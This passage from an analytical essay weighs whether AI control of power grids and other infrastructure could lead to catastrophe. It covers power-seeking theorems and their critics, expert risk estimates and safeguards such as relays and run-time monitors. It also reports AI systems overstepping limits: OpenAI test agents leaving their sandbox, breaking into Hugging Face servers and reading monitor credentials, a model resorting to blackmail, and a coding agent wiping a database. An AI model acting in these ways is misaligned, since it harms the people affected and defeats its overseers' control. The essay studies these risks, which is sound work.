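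| Six or more of each | Fastest improvement, but more and more runs then fell | Falling runs headed towards −4,500,000 |
| AI adopters also limited to nearby actions | Stable | −970,000 at the end |

Performance therefore began to decline at about six adopters of each kind. The figure is approximate because one passage in the paper describes performance as still stable at six but cites the results for three.

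Tapia and colleagues explain this by the range of actions open to each operator. An operator with a wide range occasionally makes a choice that is both bad and very large. The next operator to act may be unable to compensate because it is the wrong kind of operator, has reached its own limits or also makes a mistake. Operators without AI can make only small mistakes, so they act as a buffer, and a grid with too many AI adopters loses that buffer. RAND's summary for general readers gives a different reason, that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. The model doesn't represent confusion, so the paper's explanation is better. The summary also mentions thousands of simulations, but the settings in the paper come to roughly 1,400 runs.

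The results are better evidence about wide menus than about AI. When the researchers ran the original model, in which every operator has the full menu, many runs fell in the same way and none recovered. Three other advantages of AI (faster decisions, more reliable communications and a better chance of choosing the best option) did not cause a collapse. A real AI system might also make fewer large errors than the formula assumes. The model has no overloaded lines or failing substations, so it cannot produce a cascade. RAND published the paper without formal peer review. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a central authority able to move several operators at once might reverse the fall, and real grids have something like this in their control rooms. The simulation is still a useful warning about trials, because a pilot with one or three adopters would have looked like a success.

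### The outages of November 2026

Over a few days in November 2026, so many American systems failed that people wondered whether an AI was responsible. The official findings point to ordinary faults that spread by the routes described above.

Microsoft's email and messaging services went down around the world on 12 November for about a day. According to the company's preliminary report, summarised in IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?*, a software defect had gone unnoticed in its gateway servers since July. About 14 per cent of capacity was already out of service for another reason when a routine switchover sent extra traffic through the gateway. As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to the others, as in the transmission-line cascade, until more than 80 per cent had failed at the worst point. With normal traffic, each remaining server would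 then have faced more than five times its usual share.

The next day the FAA stopped departures nationwide. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, a flood of data disrupted radio and radar at 17 of 22 regional control centres for nearly five hours, though some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, not all because of the ground stop. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the preliminary findings that the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress in December. A technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, had trouble installing a router because the fibre-optic line had a fault he did not know about. He forced the installation through, which set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line. His employer,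 L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router.

FOX 2 Detroit's *Is it AI?* recounts that on 16 November JPMorgan Chase had an outage, which the bank attributed to a software bug, and United Airlines reported a system failure that delayed its departures. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* lists technical causes for the FAA, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase failures, but not for United's. Workday, a human resources company, also had a failure that week. It happened during a test of the company's disaster recovery site, according to Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*.

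Much of the speculation came after Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told Fox News that an unnamed contact in the technology industry thought "SI", or superintelligence, could be responsible. But Mullin described the incidents as unrelated and said he was 98 per cent certain they were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK says officials and the four organisations have reported no evidence of malicious AI activity. Microsoft ruled out AI agents, and Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" in the FAA's case.

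In a less dramatic theory, AI plays an indirect role. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) relays reporting by *The Guardian* that cites specialists who say AI models now find software flaws faster than companies can safely fix them, so hurried repairs cause more accidents. That may well be happening somewhere, but it fits the two best-documented cases poorly, because the FAA's contractor was replacing an old copper connection and Microsoft traced its defect to an earlier upgrade of network capacity.

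These outages support the argument's fourth premise, that failures spread, since a single router disrupted air traffic across a continent. They don't support the second premise, which concerns a faulty proxy. Engineers corrected each failure within hours or days, partly because everybody could see it.

### From outage to catastrophe

Whether an outage is a catastrophe depends on how large an area it covers, how long it lasts, how many people die and whether anyone can restore what was lost. A failure can be extreme in one respect and mild in the others. Microsoft's outage, for example, was worldwide but lasted a day.

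The Texas blackout of February 2021 covered a much smaller area but was far deadlier. A severe freeze disabled power stations and gas wells, and the grid operator, ERCOT, cut off customers to keep the rest of the system running. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for several days. Some of the cuts hit gas facilities, which further reduced the fuel supply to power stations. The state's health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two-thirds of them from hypothermia. BuzzFeed News compared total deaths with the number expected for the time of year and estimated that the storm killed about 700 people.

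Texas had some 29 million people, so that is between 8 and 24 deaths per million. At that rate, between 70,000 and 190,000 people would have died worldwide. In the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković set a rough threshold for a global catastrophe. They wrote that an event that killed 10,000 people would not count, and one that killed 10 million would. The Texas death toll is far below that range, and even the worldwide equivalent would be near its lower end.

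The event looks different when measured by its economic cost. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the cost at 80 to 130 billion dollars. That is about 75 on the scale proposed by Stix and colleagues, well above their boundary of 62 for bounded loss of control. Yet ERCOT ended the emergency power cuts within four days.

The grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine, power stations would have begun to disconnect automatically. ERCOT said that the state had been less than five minutes from a complete blackout, which might have lasted weeks.

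Puerto Rico is a better guide to the effect of a long blackout. Hurricane Maria wrecked the island's grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about 11 months for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the first six months, in a population of about 3.3 million. That is roughly 900 deaths per million people, almost 40 times the higher estimate for Texas, although the hurricane also destroyed roads, homes and clinics. At that rate, about 7 million people would die worldwide, which is below Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of 10 million.

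Puerto Rico, however, received crews, fuel and generators from the mainland, and many residents left. If most regions failed at once, there would be nowhere to send help from, and deaths would probably rise steeply once water treatment stopped and stocks of food, fuel and medicine ran out. No recorded failure has approached that scale, so the rates from Texas and Puerto Rico cannot be used to predict what would happen.

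A global catastrophe would therefore require failures across grids with no electrical connection, which could only come from shared software, shared suppliers or a common shock such as a war. The outages would also have to last for months. Software faults usually leave equipment intact, so operators can restart even a whole country's grid, as they did in Spain and Portugal within a day of the April 2025 blackout. For power to stay off for months, a failure would have to destroy equipment such as large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace, or defeat every attempt to restart. Protective relays exist largely to prevent such damage to equipment.

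Martin reaches a similar judgement in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* about the wider set of scenarios in which AI makes society more fragile. One is a cascading collapse, in which a computer virus spreads through linked AI services and tens of millions of people lose access to money and essential services, though people eventually rebuild. Martin rates these scenarios as highly plausible but only moderate or low in severity, because there is no clear path from them to existential catastrophe unless dangerous weapons spread. Martin acknowledges that the ratings are based on intuition.

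AI systems could also hinder recovery even when the equipment is undamaged. The influence-seeking systems Christiano describes would still be running after power returned, and a region that depends on a system it cannot switch off might restart the controller that failed.

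## The reply that such failures are unlikely

An AI system in charge of infrastructure could cause a lasting catastrophe only if five premises are all true: people give it authority, its proxy is faulty, nobody corrects it in time, the failure spreads, and society cannot recover. A critic needs only to reject one premise or show that several are doubtful. The critics include computer scientists, philosophers, a psychologist and opponents of the technology industry, and they often disagree with one another.

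### Machines without a survival instinct

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that people mistakenly expect machines to have the drives that evolution gave humans. Animals that struggled to survive and dominate left more offspring. AI systems did not evolve this way, so they should lack that drive unless somebody builds it in.

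The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that disaster stories need people and machines to be brilliant and stupid at the same time. In these stories, engineers skilled enough to build an extremely capable system put it in charge without testing it, and a system that can outthink everybody makes elementary mistakes about what its instructions mean. On this view, a program that understands a power grid well enough to run it would also understand that nobody wants a hospital to lose power.

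Many formal arguments about power-seeking treat a future AI system as a simple reinforcement learner, although psychologists think reinforcement learning explains only a small part of human thought. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that if a system is clever enough to disempower humanity, researchers should not use a model too simple to represent the reasons against doing so. He calls this the wise fool problem.

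Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why a system that directs air traffic would need desires at all, since most technology does its job without wanting anything. If it did have desires, its training would make it more likely to want to direct air traffic than any of the countless other things it could want. Gallow raises both doubts but sets them aside to examine the rest of the argument.

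Critics of LeCun usually answer that a system can seek to preserve itself without a survival instinct, because it cannot finish its task once it has been switched off. When Stuart Russell made this point in a public exchange in 2019, LeCun replied that one would have to be incredibly stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. His reply relies on people being competent, and their record is mixed. The officials behind Robodebt, for example, deployed a formula that their own lawyers had questioned.

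Pinker's objection assumes that a system acts on what it understands. The traffic controllers that kept cars waiting on a ramp had no concept of a passenger, so they had not misread an instruction. Language models do have such concepts. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a small test based on Russell's story of a machine that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the same sole aim, and to say whether it would do this. It refused and explained that the point was to save lives. But one conversation is weak evidence of how a model will act, and Claude Opus 4 could resort to blackmail even after acknowledging that blackmail was unethical.

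A related problem is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system performs well in training but has learned a goal that produces the wrong behaviour in new conditions. Thorstad cites a program that learned to open chests with keys. In a setting with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another program learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, then cut down whole forests where they were scarce. He points out that these programs were very simple, and argues that broader training makes such mistakes less likely.

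That seems right for a language model trained on much of human writing. A grid controller trained in a simulator is more like the tree harvester. If the simulated grid always had ample reserves, the controller might use them up just as fast when they were scarce. The objection weakens the faulty-proxy premise much more for AI agents than for the narrow controllers that already act alone. It is also a reason to expect less resistance to correction, but staff could still fail to notice a fault.

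### What the power-seeking theorems leave out

Alexander Turner and colleagues' theorem, that most reward functions favour keeping options open, has attracted more precise criticism. Thorstad's objection begins before the mathematics, with three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- Many agents are likely to pursue power.
- Many agents are likely to pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

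An argument for existential catastrophe needs the last of these, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Gallow's example is perhaps more useful. Being a billionaire would help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take too much of his time and probably fail. Likewise, control over more breakers might help an agent prevent power cuts, but that doesn't show how much control it would seek or what it would sacrifice to get it.

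Slightly wrong goals are not enough to cause a catastrophe either. Thorstad notes that a system that put a little too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to care far too little about whether it disempowered people, or want something else so much that getting it outweighed everything people would lose.

He then raises three objections to the theorem itself. The first is that it concerns the wrong behaviour, avoiding shutdown. This is dangerous in an agent that is already doing harm, but it does not show that an agent would set out to do harm. The second is that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense. The third is that they define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which an agent that wanted to save the whales would also seek.

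This objection has less force for infrastructure than for the general argument about AI takeover. An AI controlling a power grid can cause harm by pursuing a faulty proxy for its intended goal, even if it has no ambition to rule people. If it also avoided shutdown, that would be enough to stop operators from correcting it.

Thorstad's next objection is a thought experiment. The theorem works by counting outcomes, as in the earlier example with one shutdown outcome and four others. If engineers replaced the shutdown outcome with Dreamland, a world of 100 harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave, a random ranking would put one of those states first about 96 per cent of the time (100 out of 104). By the same reasoning, most agents would enter Dreamland, and the danger would have a simple technical fix.

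Defenders of the theorem could reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad sympathises, but points out that this reply gives up the counting argument. If 100 states can matter no more than one, the fact that shutdown is a single state does not show that an agent would avoid it.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that the theorem describes what would happen if someone swapped an agent's values around. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and no other state at more than 2 will shut down. Most ways of reassigning those values among the states would make it stay on, but the agent acts on the values it has. The theorem worries people because it suggests that training could easily have produced one of the swapped versions. Thorstad compares the agent to a passer-by who helps an old woman across the street. The passer-by could commit many crimes against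 her instead, but the number of possible crimes doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not give him random values.

How well the comparison works depends on how reliably training instils the intended values, and Thorstad acknowledges that Turner's original model contains no training. Krakovna and Kramar's later theorem includes training but rests on a disputed assumption about what training leaves open. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that agents choose optimally, and cover agents that choose at random or from what they have learned. Their result applies when the decision process can be redirected towards many different targets. This makes it relevant to more realistic systems, but it still describes only the targets engineers could have given a system. An operator wants to know which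 target they chose and how far the system might be from it.

### An agent with random desires

To model complete ignorance of an agent's goals, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, with desires picked at random from all possible desires, and works out which choices would be rational for her. He finds that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards options that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, new technology or self-improvement.

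The bias against chance has a simple mathematical source. If Sia's desires for different outcomes are independent and follow the same bell curve, the spread of values that an act might have for her is proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where the p's are the probabilities of its possible outcomes. A certain outcome gives 1, a coin toss gives 0.71, and ten equally likely outcomes give 0.32. An act with a larger spread is more likely to be the best one available, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent, where a choice without any bias would give 33 per cent each.

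The bias towards later choices can be much stronger. Suppose Sia sees ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. Today's prize has a one-in-ten chance of being her favourite, so nine times out of ten she will wait. But Gallow shows that liking choices is different from wanting to survive. In another game, Sia can take a safe option that keeps her alive but ends the game, or the bias can lead her to play a round of Russian roulette, which carries a one-in-six risk of death but gives her further choices if she lives.

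He is also unsure whether a world without people would offer Sia more choices or fewer, because agents keep forcing decisions on one another. Even if it offered more, eliminating humanity would only be more likely than some alternative, and might still be very unlikely. Similarly, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but both picks are unlikely.

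*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the most careful defence of the idea. Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. He proves that, under several precise versions of this definition, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one. Under some versions, it is more likely to.

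Tarsney also proves that no such ranking can cover every choice. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have one of two kinds of influence over them. A veto lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to one half, leaving one sixth for each of the others. The table shows the best chance of satisfaction each kind of influence gives two different agents.

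| What the agent wants | With a veto | With a boost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| To avoid one outcome, and any of the other three will do | 100% | 83% | Veto |
| To get one particular outcome | 33% | 50% | Boost |

Neither kind of influence is more powerful in general, so an engineer can't predict which one an agent will choose just from the claim that agents seek power. The engineer would also have to know something about the agent's goals.

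Predictions are easier when an agent has a chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position serves any goal better, and Tarsney shows that near-absolute power is almost as attractive. But he thinks the theory may predict very little in a world of many competing actors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. A grid controller operates in that sort of world, among protective relays, neighbouring operators and a government that can send technicians to disconnect it.

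Tarsney thinks that if power-seeking is a default tendency, it would be hard to be very confident before deployment that training had removed it. In his view, a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power is more than enough to worry about. He does not argue that real systems will have anything like random goals. So developers who reject the theorems still need evidence about their own system.

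The critics also disagree with each other on some points. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, while Gallow finds that a random agent would tend to preserve them. This matters in practice because an agent indifferent to keeping its goals has less reason to resist retraining. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, which is often left unstated.

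Together, these objections make it hard to infer from mathematics alone that AI systems will resist correction. They don't affect the rest of the case for the failed-correction premise. Robodebt went uncorrected for years even though no agent was seeking power, and the evidence from shutdown experiments with language models doesn't depend on the theorems.

### Intelligence and physical power

A different reply grants that AI may become very intelligent but denies that intelligence brings control. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, an illusion that distorts policy. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper?* (2024), an earlier version of his argument, calls it unrealistic to assume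 that superior calculation would give a machine unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions. It also criticises people for attributing human desires and a will to survive to machines.

If a region's power stations can produce at most 1,000 megawatts, an AI system cannot make them produce 1,100, however intelligent it is. Replacing a damaged transformer still takes a factory, a lorry and a crew. The system cannot measure the state of a line that has no sensor, and many of the people it would need to persuade have competing interests and the right to refuse.

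AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes the argument that this reply disputes, which is that AI systems would gradually gain control of the future because their far greater intelligence would give them better access to power and resources than people have. The post says this argument has gaps, but that others may be able to fill them.

The best answer is that people connect AI systems in infrastructure to equipment that already has physical power, so the systems don't have to acquire it. MCAS was much less intelligent than the pilots, but it could move the tail of an airliner. A dispatch program commands thousands of megawatts because a utility connected it to the generators. Systems that only advise can still have physical effects through the people who follow their advice, as when control room operators accept a wrong line rating and overload the line.

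Physical limits are a weak objection to the claim that an AI system could do great harm, but a much stronger one to the claim that nobody could recover from it, provided that people keep an alternative they can switch to. A controller that caused a blackout would still depend on human crews for repairs and fuel. A takeover would require systems that could manage without people, or people who kept supplying them. In a region that had come to depend on its controller, people might keep supplying it voluntarily.

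### Slow adoption and human choice

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to reorganise their buildings and the way people worked. Adoption is slower still in safety-critical fields, because organisations must test a system and regulators must accept it.

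Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people decide how much authority to give AI systems. People can limit a system in many ways without approving its every action, including audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and narrow permissions. A system would have to prove reliable in less important decisions before people trusted it with important ones. One that took its instructions far too literally would fail in that earlier work, long before anyone used it in a power station.

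The electricity industry has so far behaved much as they would expect, since only a minority of grid operators use AI in daily operations. Road transport fits their view less well. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and it did not offer driverless rides to the general public until 2020. Waymo's paid rides later grew quickly, from about 250,000 a week in spring 2025 to more than 400,000 by early 2026. Waymo had tested the cars for years, but the San Francisco blackout exposed a weakness that appeared only when hundreds of them needed help at once.

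Government has been less cautious. In June 2025, two months after the essay appeared, ProPublica reported that a member of the Department of Government Efficiency had used a language model to identify contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The program read only the beginning of each contract and valued some at $34 million when they were worth as little as $35,000. Veterans Affairs said its own employees made the final decisions. Aircraft need a regulator's certification, but this program did not, and neither did the coding agent that wiped a company's production database that summer.

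These cases suggest that adoption is slow where someone outside the organisation must approve a system, but can be very fast where a manager or engineer can simply start using it. The unapproved use of chatbots by utility staff that Thapa and colleagues describe would be an example of fast adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast may therefore be right about breakers but wrong about the documents and advice that their operators rely on.

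Testing in low-stakes settings can also miss dangerous conditions, because they are often rare. If a severe freeze comes on average once in 20 years, a three-year trial will probably not include one, so a controller could pass it and still have a flaw that makes it fail in a severe freeze. And people can decide at each step to give AI systems more authority without anyone having chosen the overall result. In Critch and Russell's production web scenario, each company chose to automate because its competitors did.

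Narayanan and Kapoor's reply bears most directly on the authority premise. It gives good reason to think that learned systems will not run whole grids on their own soon, but it is weaker evidence about whether they eventually will. Slow adoption gives engineers time to find faults, but during that time an operator may also lose the staff who know how to run the grid by hand.

### Distraction from present harms

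Some critics object less to the argument than to the attention it receives. The Internet Governance Project contends that the myth of an all-powerful AGI diverts resources from the immediate risks of specific applications and creates a climate of fear that leads to overregulation and central control of the digital economy. Hanna and Bender, in *The Myth of AGI* (2025), and the AI Now Institute, in *The AGI Mythology*, are suspicious of the AI companies. AI Now describes the claim that AGI will transform society as central to the industry's pitch to investors. Some of these critics fear too much regulation, while others want firmer limits on the companies.

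Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* adds that AGI is too poorly defined to guide research and distracts from goals that people could achieve soon. It cites a poll by the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, in which 77 per cent said they would rather prioritise systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than pursue AGI directly. Although the poll is good evidence of what researchers want to build, it is poor evidence that they consider worry about catastrophe a distraction, because a researcher who feared catastrophe would probably give the same answer.

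Thorstad makes a more careful version of the complaint. Fear of existential risk from AI influenced a British summit in 2023 and a proposed law in California, and the Future of Life Institute, which works on such risks, received more than $600 million. He argues that concern on this scale needs an equally strong argument. If the argument is weaker than its supporters think, some of the money would be better spent on poverty, global health and climate change.

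The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried them more than catastrophe throughout. However, the study measured only public opinion, and a parliamentary committee with time for one inquiry, or a foundation with a fixed budget, does have to choose between the two.

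In infrastructure, the two concerns often call for the same measures. A benefits office that publishes its decision rules and answers its telephone protects claimants now, and a utility that keeps trained dispatchers reduces both the harm from ordinary faults and the danger of dependence. The two concerns conflict more over work that matters only if very capable agents arrive, such as training systems to be neutral about shutdown. Even if the argument takes up too much attention, that isn't evidence against any of its five premises.

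### How likely experts think it is

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made one of the most explicit estimates in 2021, in a report on whether power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. Powerful AI agents become possible and affordable to build (65 per cent), and people have strong incentives to build them (80). It is much harder to make them safe than to make them merely attractive to use (40). Some seek power in ways that do great harm (65), this grows into the disempowerment of all humanity (40), and the result is an existential catastrophe (95). The total is

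0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5 per cent

Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The result of his original calculation depends heavily on the disputed steps. If Thorstad persuaded a reader to lower the chance of harmful power-seeking from 65 to 5 per cent, and the reader changed nothing else, the result would be 0.4 per cent.

Surveys show a similar spread. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Some of them received a version of the question that specified people's inability to control AI as the cause. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting world events, debated their estimates for months.

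| Who answered | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
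| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% |

The first two rows cannot both be right, because losing control is only one way in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment and so cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Different researchers answered the two versions, and naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Such a large difference from wording alone suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate. Only about 15 per cent of invited researchers took part, and those most interested in the subject may have been more willing to answer.

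The superforecasters' lower estimates are not obviously more accurate. The superforecasters earned their good record on questions that resolve within a year or two, and no one has a record of forecasting extinction. Both groups also answered before AI agents were in wide use, so either might answer differently now.

The *International AI Safety Report* gives no single estimate of how likely loss of control is. Its 2025 edition records that some experts consider it implausible, some expect it, and some see a modest probability that deserves attention because the harm would be so great. The 2026 edition still describes opinion as deeply divided.

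None of the survey questions in the table mentions infrastructure. A researcher who answered 5 per cent may have been thinking of an engineered disease, an automated army or the slow loss of human influence. A catastrophe that began with a grid controller would account for only part of that 5 per cent, and the surveys don't measure how much.

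## The reply that such failures would be caught

Someone who expects AI systems to cause occasional harm may still doubt that it would end in catastrophe. Infrastructure already contains equipment that stops dangerous actions no matter who or what ordered them. Large failures also tend to follow smaller ones, which give people a chance to find the fault. How reassuring either point is depends on what people measure and how soon they check the results.

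### Safeguards that ignore the AI's decisions

The most common independent safeguard on a grid is the protective relay. It measures the current in a power line with its own sensor and compares the reading with a set value. If the current stays too high for too long, the relay opens a circuit breaker. A widely used international standard gives the delay as

seconds before tripping = 0.14k ÷ ((I/Iₛ)^0.02 − 1)

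where I is the current, Iₛ the set value and k a multiplier that an engineer chooses. With k at 1, the relay waits about 10 seconds at twice the set current and about 3 seconds at ten times. At or below the set value it never trips. Nothing in the formula comes from the control room, so a dispatch program that overloads a line cannot delay the relay.

That holds only while the relay is independent. Many modern relays are small computers, and engineers can change their settings over a network. Suppose a utility let an AI tool raise both the line's rating and the relay's setting on windy days. One wrong estimate of the wind would then overload the line and weaken its protection at once.

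Power stations and gas plants also have safety shutdown systems, which engineers build separately from the ordinary controls, with their own sensors, computer and valves. A common design has three sensors and stops the plant when any two report danger. If each sensor has a 1 per cent chance of failing to respond, the chance that at least two fail is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03 per cent

as long as nothing makes them fail together. Railways have something similar in interlocking, equipment that stops signallers and programs alike from setting conflicting routes for two trains. A badly designed AI timetable could make every train late, but the interlocking would still keep it from sending two trains onto the same stretch of track.

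Reserve rules apply before anything fails. Grid operators normally plan so that the system can survive losing any one component. In the dispatch problem, this means the reserve R must be at least as large as the output of the biggest generator. If that generator produces 1,000 megawatts, an AI controller that wrongly shut it down would cause no blackout. But the rule covers only one loss at a time, and a program that runs 3,000 megawatts of home batteries could disconnect all of them with one bad instruction. Operators should count the program as a component too, because a reserve sized only for generators and lines would be too small to cover that loss.

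A run-time monitor is the safeguard designed most directly for complex controllers. In the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the equipment while a much simpler one stands by. Engineers can prove how the simple controller will behave. The monitor tracks the state of the equipment and switches control to the simple controller while it can still recover the situation.

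The hard part is handing over early enough. Suppose a learned controller decides how much power flows down a line that can carry 100 megawatts, and that it can raise the flow by at most 2 megawatts a second. The monitor checks every 10 seconds, and the simple controller needs 5 seconds to take over. Then

handover point = limit − fastest rise × (time between checks + time to take over) = 100 − 2 × (10 + 5) = 70 megawatts

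A monitor that waited until the flow reached 90 could act too late. Checking every second would raise the handover point to 88, so more frequent checks also let the operator use more of the line.

This calculation needs a worst-case rate of change, which engineers can supply for a power line but hardly for an AI agent that writes programs and uses tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes "runtime assurance" and "interruptibility" among ten principles for managing agents. It also says that the evidence and practice behind the ten vary considerably in maturity, and that arrangements with many agents are among the least settled.

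Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 technical report from two international standards bodies that discusses putting non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls. They infer that high autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time.

Independent safeguards weaken the argument for catastrophe where it most needs support, because they protect the equipment whose loss could keep the power off for months. But they protect it by disconnecting it, which leaves customers without power. In the 2003 blackout, automatic disconnection preserved lines for later use, but 50 million people lost power.

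### Harm that stays within the limits

None of these safeguards would have stopped the program that left 20,000 old houses without heating all night to keep average outage minutes low. Disconnecting houses reduces the current, so no relay detects an overload. Pressures and temperatures at the power stations stay in their normal range, so nothing shuts down. Supply matches demand and the reserve is intact. A run-time monitor of frequency and line flows would show normal readings until morning. The danger is to the people in the unheated houses, and the grid has no sensors in their bedrooms.

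An engineer could have the monitor check for power cuts that exceed the two-hour limit during a freeze. Such a limit is easier to write than a complete objective, because it only has to state what is unacceptable, while an objective has to weigh everything people want. But somebody has to think of the limit beforehand, and the worst surprises come from needs that nobody wrote into either the objective or the monitor.

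Government offices have very few automatic safeguards of this kind. A benefits program has no physical limit, such as a maximum current or pressure, that could trigger one. The nearest equivalent to a relay is a rule that an officer must check each demand for money before it goes out, and Robodebt removed that check. When a harmful decision breaks no limit, people have to catch it, so how quickly they notice matters a great deal.

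### Whether small failures come first

The optimistic argument is that a fault able to do great damage will usually do a little damage first, and that people will then find and repair it. A simple formula shows when this works:

chance of at least one severe failure before the repair = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Here q is the share of failures that are severe, and n is the number of failures before somebody repairs the fault. Suppose a fault causes one failure a week and 1 in 100 is severe. The chance of at least one severe failure is about 2 per cent if the repair takes two weeks, 11 per cent if it takes 12 weeks and 93 per cent if it takes five years.

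The formula assumes that mild and severe failures have the same cause, but a controller that goes wrong only in a deep freeze gives no weekly warnings. The formula also assumes that someone recognises a mild failure as a failure. Nobody could overlook the outages of November 2026, so less visible failures test the argument better. Two from the summer of 2026 have unusually exact dates. Both involved OpenAI's agents during training or testing, and neither agent was running infrastructure.

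### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other developers. The models were taking a test of offensive computer skills, and they had left the isolated test environment to look for the answers. OpenAI said they had gone to extreme lengths to pursue a narrow testing goal.

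Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's later technical report, says that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Nothing in the account suggests that the agents used these credentials to stop the tool from detecting them, but a safeguard is hardly independent of the system it monitors if that system can read its credentials.

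Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Hindustan Times dates the compromise of Hugging Face's servers to 11–13 July. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, largely with its own AI. It knew that an AI agent system was responsible, but not whose system it was.

OpenAI took longer to understand what had happened. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), it contacted Hugging Face about the published attack on 16 July and found the intrusion into its own systems on 19 July. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that had turned up in its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI wrote in its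 statement on 21 July that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, but acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on Hugging Face's servers by the time the two teams made contact.

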